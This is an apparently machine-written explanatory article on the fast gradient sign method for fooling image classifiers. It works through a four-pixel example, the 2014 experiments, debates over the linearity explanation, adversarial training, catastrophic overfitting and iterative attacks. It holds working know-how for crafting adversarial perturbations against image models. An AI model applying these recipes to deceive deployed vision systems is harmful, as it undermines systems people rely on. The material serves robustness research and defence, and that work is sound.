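The score has fallen from 0.8 to −0.4, the probability of class A from 0.69 to 0.40, and the classifier now answers B.

The first-order approximation predicts that the loss will rise from 0.37 to 0.74, but it actually rises to 0.91. This error doesn't change which step is best. The loss always increases as z falls, and z is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the step that lowers z most also raises the loss most. The four-pixel classifier uses logistic regression, which converts a linear score to a probability, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that their method is exact for logistic regression.

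Random noise of the same size is much less effective. Of the 16 ways to change four pixels by ±0.15 each, only 3 change the label. One is the signed step itself. The other two reverse the sign of the change to either the third or the fourth pixel, which leaves z at −0.1. Reversing the sign for either of the heavily weighted pixels leaves the label at A.

With ε = 0.1, the signed step is the smallest L∞ perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, but its L2 length of 0.2 is more than the minimum of 0.171 needed to reach it.

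Taking the sign also discards the overall scale of the gradient. Multiplying all the weights and b by 10 raises the probability of class A to 0.9997 and shrinks the gradient for the first pixel from −1.24 to about −0.013. An attack that moved in proportion to the raw gradient would barely change the picture, but the signed step is the same as before. If the factor is 25, however, the probability is so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so its sign is 0 and the attack returns the original picture.

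### Clipping and cost

A signed step can push a pixel past black or white. If the first pixel had started at 0.05, a step of −0.15 would take it to −0.1, and clipping would reset it to 0. The pixel would then change by only a third of the planned amount. Clipping still gives the best solution to the approximate problem, because the attacker chooses each pixel independently and each one still moves as far as it can in the right direction.

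Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, clip each pixel so that it stays between 0 and 255 and within ε of its original value. A single step never changes a pixel by more than ε, but a series of steps could without clipping.

The attack needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Taking signs, adding and clipping require almost no computation in comparison. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, Inkawhich (2018) writes these operations in three lines of code, then uses another forward pass to check whether the network misclassifies the altered digit. His network takes rescaled pixels as input, and he computes the gradient on that scale but applies ε on the original scale from 0 to 1. This works because rescaling divides every pixel by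 a positive number, which doesn't change the sign of the gradient.

### Targeted and L2 versions

For a targeted attack on a chosen class t, the sign in front of the step changes:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

The difference from the untargeted step is easiest to see in a linear classifier with several classes, which has a weight vector wₖ and a probability pₖ for each class k. Before taking signs, the directions under cross-entropy are

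- untargeted: Σₖ pₖ(wₖ − w_y)
- targeted: w_t − Σₖ pₖwₖ

The untargeted direction weights each wrong class by its current probability, so it leads mostly towards the most probable wrong class. This is one reason untargeted attacks on photographs of dogs often change the predicted breed to another breed. When the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, the targeted direction is close to w_t − w_y, which raises the target class's score relative to the correct class's. In a deep network, the gradients of the logits replace the weight vectors.

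Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, target either a random class or the class that the model considers least likely. A single step does not always reach the target. In a similar experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues started from images of pure noise and took one step towards a chosen class of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The step always worked for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and the average over all ten classes was 75.3%. They expected lower rates with more classes, because a step towards one class can accidentally raise the score of another.

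Under an L2 budget the pixels compete for a shared allowance, and the size of each gradient entry matters again. The best step for the linearised loss changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient:

x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓJ(x, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₂

For the grey picture and an L2 budget of 0.2, the perturbation is (−0.171, +0.085, −0.043, +0.043), which lowers z to −0.14. The signed step of the same length lowers z only to 0. But the L2 step changes the first pixel by 0.171, more than an L∞ budget of 0.1 would allow. Clipping also weakens an L2 attack more, because the length it removes at one pixel could have been used at another.

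In one variant, Kurakin and colleagues tried dividing the gradient by its largest entry instead. The perturbation stays within an L∞ budget, but only the pixel with the steepest gradient changes by the full ε. With ε = 0.15, this brings z for the grey picture to −0.025, compared with −0.4 for the signed step.

The same ε therefore allows perturbations of very different sizes in the two norms. On a 784-pixel handwritten digit, a signed step with ε = 0.25 has an L2 length of at most 0.25 × √784 = 7. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues used to make their smaller hidden-layer network misclassify images were typically about 1.6 long.

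### The 2014 experiments

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow and colleagues altered so that GoogLeNet, an image classifier with a thousand classes, would misclassify it. According to *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the picture, the network's classification changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%.

The budget was ε = 0.007. An ordinary digital picture stores each colour value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that 0.007 is the size of one level after GoogLeNet has converted the picture to its own number scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, one level would be 1/255, or about 0.004, so GoogLeNet's scale must have been roughly twice as wide. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change was made to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and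 was too small to alter the 8-bit picture. If so, saving the altered panda as a normal image file would have erased the attack. The example shows how sensitive the network is, but an attacker who could only upload image files couldn't have used it.

The panda is a single picture. For smaller datasets Goodfellow and colleagues report error rates:

| Classifier | Pictures | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
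|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (linear) | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | Handwritten 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

The logistic regression model had misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so an error rate of 99% means the attack reversed almost all of the model's answers. Since the method is exact for this model, no other attack with the same limit on perturbation size could have done better. A maxout network is a deep network in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. The method is not exact for these networks, so their error rates are only lower bounds on what a perfect attack would achieve.

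On digits, a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and people can see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this budget by arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate changes that leave the two distinguishable, as human readers do. For CIFAR-10, they first rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a budget of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the full range.

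The results also depend on the network. The convolutional network in Inkawhich's tutorial classified 98.7% of unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 90.6% at ε = 0.1, 55.8% at 0.2, 32.5% at 0.25 and 16.5% at 0.3. Inkawhich says the perturbations start to become visible at 0.15.

### Why larger steps don't always do more harm

The tutorial's accuracy falls steadily as ε grows, but photographs behave differently. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a large classifier, on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the fast gradient sign method produced error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets all the way from 2 to 32. The accuracies of their normally trained networks show the same pattern:

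| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

The two rows come from networks at different stages of training, so the comparison between the attacks is inexact. Within each row, almost all of the drop in accuracy occurs at the smallest ε. In the second row, doubling ε from 8 to 16 even raises the accuracy slightly.

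In their work on physical attacks, Kurakin and colleagues found that accuracy stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and then fell to almost zero at 128. They suggest that large perturbations destroy the picture until even people can't recognise it. This explains the decline, but not the long plateau before it.

The plateau probably comes from curvature. The method measures the slope once, at the original picture, and then takes a step of the full size ε even if the slope changes on the way. Suppose that the four-pixel classifier's score had an extra term, 16(x₁ − 0.5)². At the grey picture this term is zero and so is its gradient, so the attacker computes the same signs as before. But along the signed step the score is now

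z = 0.8 − 8ε + 16ε²

| ε | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.16 | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| Answer | A | B | B | B | A |

The attack succeeds at ε = 0.25 but overshoots at ε = 0.4. A perfect attack can never do worse with a larger ε. An attacker using the fast gradient sign method can get the same benefit by trying several step sizes up to ε and keeping one that works. This takes one forward pass per step size.

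A larger step can still be worthwhile if the altered picture has to survive being printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed their altered pictures, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. Before printing, the classifier got 35.3% of the altered pictures right at ε = 2 and 36.3% at ε = 16, so the larger step seemed to have no advantage. On the photographs, its accuracy was 54.5% at ε = 2 but 36.4% at ε = 16. Printing and photographing had undone 61% of the successful attacks at ε = 2 and 12.5% at ε = 16. Each condition used only 102 pictures, chosen at random each time, but the gap is wide.

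### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run the method as a baseline, usually alongside stronger attacks. The most common of these is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small signed steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) plots accuracy under both attacks over a range of perturbation budgets, which for digits runs from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) uses six attacks, and the fast gradient sign method is usually the weakest of those it compares. In one of its tests, a network's accuracy fell from 66.4% on clean inputs to 27.8% under the fast gradient sign method, 23.6% under PGD and 22.6% under the attack of Carlini and Wagner.

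*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) uses the fast gradient sign method to cross-check PGD, and the two attacks give nearly the same results. One of the models is logistic regression, for which a single signed step is already the best attack within an L∞ budget, so PGD could at most equal it. Agreement on that model confirms that the code works, but it doesn't show how the attacks would compare on a deep network.

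Other attacks also use the signed step. PGD repeats it, as does VMI-FGSM, one of the six attacks in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*.

Its low cost matters most in adversarial training, where a network learns from adversarial examples that someone must keep regenerating as the weights change. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast training methods, many of which refine the single step, for example by starting from a random point near the picture. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 each time and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks:

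| Training examples from | Training time | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fast gradient sign method | 1,996 s | 37.3% |
| LIET, a refined single-step method | 2,605 s | 50.0% |
| PGD | 6,954 s | 44.3% |
| PGD, with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 50.5% |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD. This is true of plain PGD training, but the single-step methods also used weight averaging, which smooths the weights over the course of training. When PGD uses it too, the best single-step methods come close to PGD but don't surpass it, with about 40% of the computation.

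### Why resisting one step proves little

Any error that the fast gradient sign method finds within ε is real, so low accuracy under the attack is conclusive evidence that a model is vulnerable. High accuracy may only mean that the attack's single step missed errors elsewhere within ε. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers never to use the method as their only attack. They explain that its inventors, including their co-author Goodfellow, meant it to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not to measure robustness.

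Kurakin and colleagues had already seen how misleading the test can be. They trained a network on examples made with one step towards the least likely class. Its accuracy against such examples at ε = 16 was 73.9%, nearly as high as on clean pictures, but it fell to 1.5% when they used many small steps towards that class with the same ε. A network without the special training scored 0.7% against the many-step attack.

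Another of their networks, trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method, classified 88.7% of adversarial examples correctly at ε = 8 but only 76.6% of clean pictures. This happened because the formula contains the correct label y, so the perturbation carries information about the label that a network can learn to use. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They recommend replacing y with the label that the model predicts, so that the perturbation no longer carries this information.

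Single steps rely on a linear approximation of the loss. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that training on them also has a degenerate solution, in which that approximation is no longer reliable. The four-pixel classifier with the extra term is a small example, since it resists a signed step of 0.4 although some much smaller changes to the picture cause errors. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that on networks trained this way, some signed steps lower the loss instead of raising it, and that a few of these appear before the network's robustness collapses. According to *SORA* (2026), the collapse can be sudden, with accuracy under PGD falling to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rises rapidly.

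This problem is relevant to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), which tests AI agents that audit medical models. The test's main gradient-based check is the fast gradient sign method, and its "hardened" models were trained on examples made with the same method. These models resist the attack better than ordinary models do, as one would expect whether or not they are robust. The test combines this check with others, and the paper acknowledges that a single attack is "not the complete picture".

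Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that attacks with many steps succeed more often than attacks with one. Extra steps give an attacker more chances to find an error within the same perturbation budget, so if multi-step attacks do worse, something is probably wrong with the evaluation. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a defence called Sabre whose original evaluation would have failed this check. The evaluation reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of the fast gradient sign method, and correcting a single line of code was enough to break the defence.

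## Does linearity explain why one step works?

Goodfellow and colleagues presented the fast gradient sign method partly as evidence for a theory. Earlier guesses had blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They argued instead that the networks are too linear:

1. In a linear model with many inputs, tiny changes to every input add up to a large change in the score.
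2. Trained networks are close to linear around the pictures they classify.
3. A step that would be right for a linear model therefore fools them too, and linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples.

The first premise is simple arithmetic. If a linear model has n pixels and its weights have a mean absolute size of m, a signed step of ε shifts the score by εmn. In the four-pixel classifier, m is 2 and n is 4, so the shift is 8ε. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, it is 196m. The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise shifts the score much less because most of its effects cancel. If all 784 weights had the same absolute size, random changes of ±0.25 would typically shift the score by only about 7m.

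The second premise, that networks are nearly linear, comes from how people build them. Maxout units and ReLUs (units that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones) consist of straight pieces, and designers chose them because nearly linear functions are easier to train. Sigmoid units are curved, but designers tune sigmoid networks so that most units stay in the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight.

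Szegedy and colleagues had suggested instead that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" scattered densely among ordinary images, like the rational numbers among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turns this analogy into a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier scores 100% on any random test, yet every test case has errors arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin point out that nobody has explained why a network would learn such a strange rule.

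### Evidence for the linear account

If errors sit in pockets, moving further along the signed direction should soon restore the right answer, whereas a roughly linear network should stay wrong once the image has crossed the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's ten logits for a handwritten 4 as ε varied. The lines were visibly made of straight pieces, and the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of ε.

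The stability counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. The straight pieces are weaker evidence for the linearity explanation, because a maxout network consists of piecewise linear functions and its logits must be piecewise linear along any line. The explanation depends on how long the pieces are near the original picture, but the plot extends to values of ε so large that the digit is no longer recognisable.

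Two more experiments count against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of digits at ε = 0.25 when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted a single member. Averaging the networks should have removed most of these errors if they were quirks of individual networks. Different networks also tend to agree on the wrong label, which would be unlikely if each had its own pockets.

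Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which isn't linear at all. It gives a class a high probability only near a stored centre, and the probability falls quickly in every direction. Under the signed step with ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A maxout network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%.

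The contrast is even greater on pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues tested several digit classifiers on 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, a linear softmax classifier on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. The linear account predicts this, because a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data.

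The RBF network is weak evidence for nonlinearity as a defence, though. It still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, and it generalises badly because its units respond only to inputs close to their centres. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with quadratic units, every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its own training set. They saw a tension between making models easy to train and making them hard to fool.

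### Do more pixels make a model more vulnerable?

Tanay and Griffin object to the first premise. The shift w·r grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score w·x that the attacker has to overcome, so their ratio stays the same if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. Suppose we replace each pixel of the grey four-pixel picture with a block of four identical pixels, give each new pixel the original pixel's weight, and multiply b by four. The score rises from 0.8 to 3.2 and the shift from 8ε to 32ε, so the attacker still needs ε = 0.1.

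They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s by enlarging the pictures from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small pictures and 31 on the large ones. Dividing each length by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change of 0.16 per pixel for both sizes. The large pictures were no easier to attack, even though they had more than 50 times as many pixels.

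Linearity in many dimensions isn't enough by itself to produce adversarial examples either. Tanay and Griffin made two classes of 100 × 100 pictures. The left half was random noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one and white in the other. A linear classifier with all 10,000 pixels as inputs learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Following its gradient turns a black right half grey and then white. By then the picture really does belong to the other class, so the classifier has no adversarial examples.

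This refutes the claim that "linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient", but not the more careful version, also in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper, that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. Enlarging a picture is also a special case, because every new pixel repeats a signal that the model already uses. Suppose instead that we add a border of 96 pixels to the four-pixel picture. These pixels are always 0.5 in the data, and the model gives half of them a weight of 0.1 and the other half −0.1. Their contributions cancel, so the score of every normal picture is unchanged. But the absolute weights now add up to 17.6 instead of 8, and the smallest successful ε falls from 0.1 to 0.045. With 960 border pixels it would be below 0.008. The extra dimensions make this model more vulnerable because it gives weight to pixels that carry no information.

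### Boundaries that lie too close to the data

The border example is a case of what Tanay and Griffin call boundary tilting. Real pictures fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A classifier has to separate the classes on that sheet, but the training data don't determine how the boundary runs outside the sheet. The boundary can cross the sheet at a right angle, so that a picture has to change a lot to reach it, or tilt until it lies close to the whole sheet. Both boundaries classify real pictures the same way.

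For linear classifiers, they make this exact by comparing a classifier with the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns a picture to the class whose average picture is closer. They use the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors to measure the strength of the adversarial examples, assuming that the boundary passes close to the midpoint between the two averages. At 0°, the attacker has to move the average picture of one class halfway to the average of the other to change the answer, but near 90° a tiny step is enough.

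Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data barely vary has almost no effect on accuracy in an ordinary test. In one calculation, for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the answer for only 0.2% of pictures.

They expect tilting to be strongest when a classifier overfits, and find that regularisation, which discourages large weights, reduces it. Szegedy and colleagues' results for weight decay fit this. Adversarial examples were further from the original digits when weight decay was stronger, but the classifier also made more errors on clean digits, which suggests that some of the lost sensitivity was useful.

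Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of this vulnerability arises because networks trained for accuracy use patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. They altered training images until a network assigned each one to another class, relabelled the images with that class, and trained a new network on them. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class.

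Both accounts are compatible with the second premise, because neither requires the network to be nonlinear. They differ in what a remedy would sacrifice. If the boundary leans because of overfitting, better regularisation should straighten it without losing accuracy. If it leans towards fragile but predictive patterns, a robust model has to give up some information that an ordinary one uses.

Tanay and Griffin's other objection is that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers look different from those that fool deep networks. A linear classifier of 3s and 7s has weights that resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, and fooling it takes visible changes. The perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet looked like noise and was invisible in the image. The success of the signed step against linear digit classifiers therefore does little to explain why such small steps work on photographs.

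### How straight are real networks?

The second premise is about the region between a picture and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an exact way to inspect that region. A ReLU network is linear until some unit switches on or off. The paper's algorithm takes a line through the input space, works through the network one layer at a time, and lists every point on the line where a unit switches. Between two neighbouring points, the network is exactly linear.

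If the strict form of the premise were true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same linear piece. In experiments, many pieces lay between them. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the signed direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random direction, but the ratio was 0.99 or lower for a quarter of the lines.

Counting pieces can be misleading, because a line with hundreds of tiny kinks may still be nearly straight. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognise this and also compare the gradient at the original picture with the gradients on the pieces along the way. These differed by more than 250% on average. They conclude that their results falsify the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

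That is a fair criticism of linearity as a description of the network, but the attack only needs the loss to rise enough over the whole step, which can happen even when much of the gradient changes. In the four-pixel classifier with the extra term 16(x₁ − 0.5)², a signed step with ε = 0.25 changes the gradient of the score by 171% of its original length, and the entry for the first pixel goes from 4 to −4. The step still lowers the score from 0.8 to −0.2. The first pixel lowers the score over the first half of the step and raises it by the same amount over the second half, so it contributes nothing overall. The other three pixels lower the score throughout the step and account for the whole fall.

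The linear explanation therefore holds only in a weaker form. A network can be quite nonlinear, but its loss tends to keep rising as the input moves in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. Whether this happens depends partly on how the network was trained.

### Training on signed steps

Training a network on its own adversarial examples tests this weaker premise. If the network stays close to linear within the perturbation budget, the signed step is close to the worst perturbation the budget allows, so a network that learns to resist it should also resist other attacks. If the network can become nonlinear within the budget, it may learn to resist only that step.

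For logistic regression there is no such escape. With labels y of +1 and −1, the loss under the worst perturbation is exactly

ln(1 + exp(ε Σ|wᵢ| − y(w·x + b)))

(Goodfellow and colleagues print this with y also multiplying the first term, probably by mistake, since the attack would then help the model on one of the classes.) The attack subtracts ε Σ|wᵢ| from the model's margin, so training shrinks weights that don't improve classification enough to offset that loss. This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds the same sum to the training loss. But the penalty from the attack fades once the model is confident enough to withstand it, whereas the weight decay penalty continues to apply.

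For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss after a signed step:

αJ(x, y) + (1 − α)J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" set α to 0.5, the first value tried, and recomputed the steps as the weights changed. On handwritten digits, this training cut a maxout network's error on signed-step examples with ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size was almost useless, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

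Accuracy on clean digits improved too. A larger network trained this way had an average error of 0.78% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size without adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues didn't see this benefit on ImageNet, where adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by slightly under 1%. They suggest that it acts as a regulariser, which helps when a network overfits a small dataset and hurts when it already underfits a large one.

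The fall from 89.4% to 17.9% looks like strong support for the linear account, but the test used the same attack as the training.

### Signs that networks learn the attack

Label leaking occurs when a network trained on signed steps does better on adversarial pictures than on clean ones. It shows that a network can learn the attack itself. In the four-pixel classifier, the step for a picture of class A always has the signs (−, +, −, +), and the step for class B has the opposite signs. A more flexible model could recognise these two patterns and infer the correct label from them without using the original picture.

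Kurakin and colleagues consider a label leaked if the network classifies the altered picture correctly when the attack used the true label, but misclassifies it when the attack didn't. When they re-examined the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, they found that it leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, so leaking explains very little of the 2014 result. Leaking disappeared in attacks with many steps, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

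Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that ε, which is harder to reconcile with the linear account. A linear model that withstands a signed step of 16 must also withstand one of 8, because its score falls steadily as the step grows. If a network withstands only the larger step, its score must change nonlinearly along the way. The researchers avoided the problem by drawing a new ε at random for every training picture, mostly small values and never more than 16.

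### Catastrophic overfitting

The clearest failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its accuracy under PGD but still resists the single-step attack. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can happen within a single epoch.

The bent four-pixel classifier shows why training can lead there. With ε = 0.4, the signed step brings the original linear classifier's score to −2.4 and its loss to 2.49. Adding the extra term lowers the loss after that step to 0.62 and leaves the loss on the clean picture unchanged, which greatly improves the training objective. But an attacker who darkens the first pixel by only 0.125 and changes the others by the full 0.4 brings the score to −1.05 and the loss to 1.35. This perturbation never appears in training, which perturbs pictures only by the single signed step.

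Wong and colleagues proposed starting the step from a random point near the picture. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that this doesn't prevent the collapse and that the randomness isn't important in itself. They also found that the collapse can happen even in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, and that in an extreme case one filter is enough to make the network highly nonlinear around a picture. They consider this local nonlinearity the main reason the training fails.

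Their remedy, GradAlign, enforces the second premise. During training, it penalises the network when the input gradient at the picture points in a different direction from the gradient at a random point within the budget. The penalty does not depend on the gradient's length, so a loss that is steep but straight is not penalised. With this penalty, signed-step training worked at larger budgets and came closer to the results of ten-step PGD training.

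GradAlign takes a lot of computation because it needs the gradient of a gradient. Other methods straighten the loss with less. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) compares four ways of altering the training pictures. Only adding noise made the network more locally linear; cutting out patches or mixing pictures together did not. The paper's explanation is that comparing gradients at two nearby points measures the network's sensitivity to noise, so training with noise improves that measure. The noise here accompanies the signed step and helps keep it accurate, which is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that noise is useless as a replacement for the step.

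Pan and Yao tested several of these remedies under the same conditions on CIFAR-10:

| Remedy | Training time | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 1,902 s | 43.1% | 5.3 |
| More noise, without clipping | 1,941 s | 47.8% | 0.4 |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 48.0% | 0.6 |

Adding more noise gives nearly the same accuracy as GradAlign in about a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, GradAlign took even longer than PGD training. The figures understate how often training collapses, because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that was most accurate against PGD on a validation set. If a network collapsed halfway through training, they reported results for a version from before the collapse. The large spread in results for the random start still reflects this instability.

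### Explanations and remedies from 2025 and 2026

Around the collapse, some signed steps lower the loss instead of raising it. A recent work, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, proposes adding a term to the training loss to discourage these steps. The term adds little computation and did well in Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 47.4%.

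*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that an attacker plants in the training data so that a network responds to it regardless of the rest of the picture. In this view, the signed perturbation is the trigger, and catastrophic overfitting resembles label leaking. LIET, one of the refined single-step methods in Pan and Yao's comparison, removes label information during training on the same suspicion. Other methods adjust the step itself. *SORA* describes a 2025 method that sets the step size for each picture based on the similarity between the starting noise and the gradient.

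Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training doesn't correct the problem once it begins. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain signed steps and saved it every 100 batches, together with a running average of its recent weights. The collapse happened between two neighbouring checkpoints:

| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
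| Accuracy on clean pictures | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the single-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine is 1 when the two attacks perturb the input in the same direction, and 0 when the single step is orthogonal to the direction in which a stronger attack finds errors. A finer recording showed the cosine falling over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, so the linear approximation fails first.

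The network with averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under PGD throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77%. Because the loss differs so little between the robust network and the collapsed one, Pan argues, training does not move the weights back towards the robust network.

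His remedy is to return to the averaged weights whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. He combined this with a more elaborate single-step method that, without the reset, collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights. The reset can come too late. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed it by one epoch, by which time the averaged weights had also deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

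The measurements are more convincing than the reset. Three of the four runs never needed a reset, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain signed-step training, whose average eventually drifts too. But the measurements fit Andriushchenko and Flammarion's curvature account, and add that the curvature persists because it barely affects the training loss.

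### Straight is not the same as steep

GradAlign makes the loss straighter and produces more robust networks. If networks were vulnerable because they are too linear, as the original theory holds, making them more linear should instead make them easier to fool. Sotoudeh and Thakur likewise found that networks trained for robustness, whether on PGD examples or with a method based on proofs, had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary networks over the same distance. They leave open whether straightness causes robustness or results from it.

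A linear classifier can be robust to small changes. The L∞ distance from an input to its boundary is |z|/Σ|wᵢ|, where z is the score and the wᵢ are the weights, so the distance is large when the weights are small compared with the score. Tanay and Griffin's classifier of black and white halves is an example. A steep slope makes a classifier vulnerable to small changes, and linearity doesn't determine how steep the slope is. Tilted boundaries and fragile features are proposed explanations for the steepness.

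Linearity does explain why a single gradient is enough to exploit a steep slope. As long as the loss keeps rising in roughly the direction of the gradient, an attacker can take the whole step at once. This often holds for ordinary networks, even though their gradients change a good deal along the way. It can fail for networks trained to resist single-step attacks, and the attacker then has to recompute the gradient before going further.

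## Attacks that take many gradient steps

An attacker who recomputes the gradient along the way needs the loss to be roughly straight only over each small step, not over the whole budget. The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues is the simplest attack of this kind. It starts from the original picture, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

where α is the step size. Clipping resets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, or past black or white. With pixel values from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That is slightly more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget, so the attack can afford a few steps in the wrong direction.

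The four-pixel classifier with the extra term 16(x₁ − 0.5)² shows the benefit. A single signed step of 0.4 overshoots and leaves z at 0.16, so the answer is still A. Steps of 0.1 with the same budget do much better:

| Step | Change to first pixel | Size of change to the others | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | A |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | A |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.16 | B |
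| 3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.64 | B |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.96 | B |
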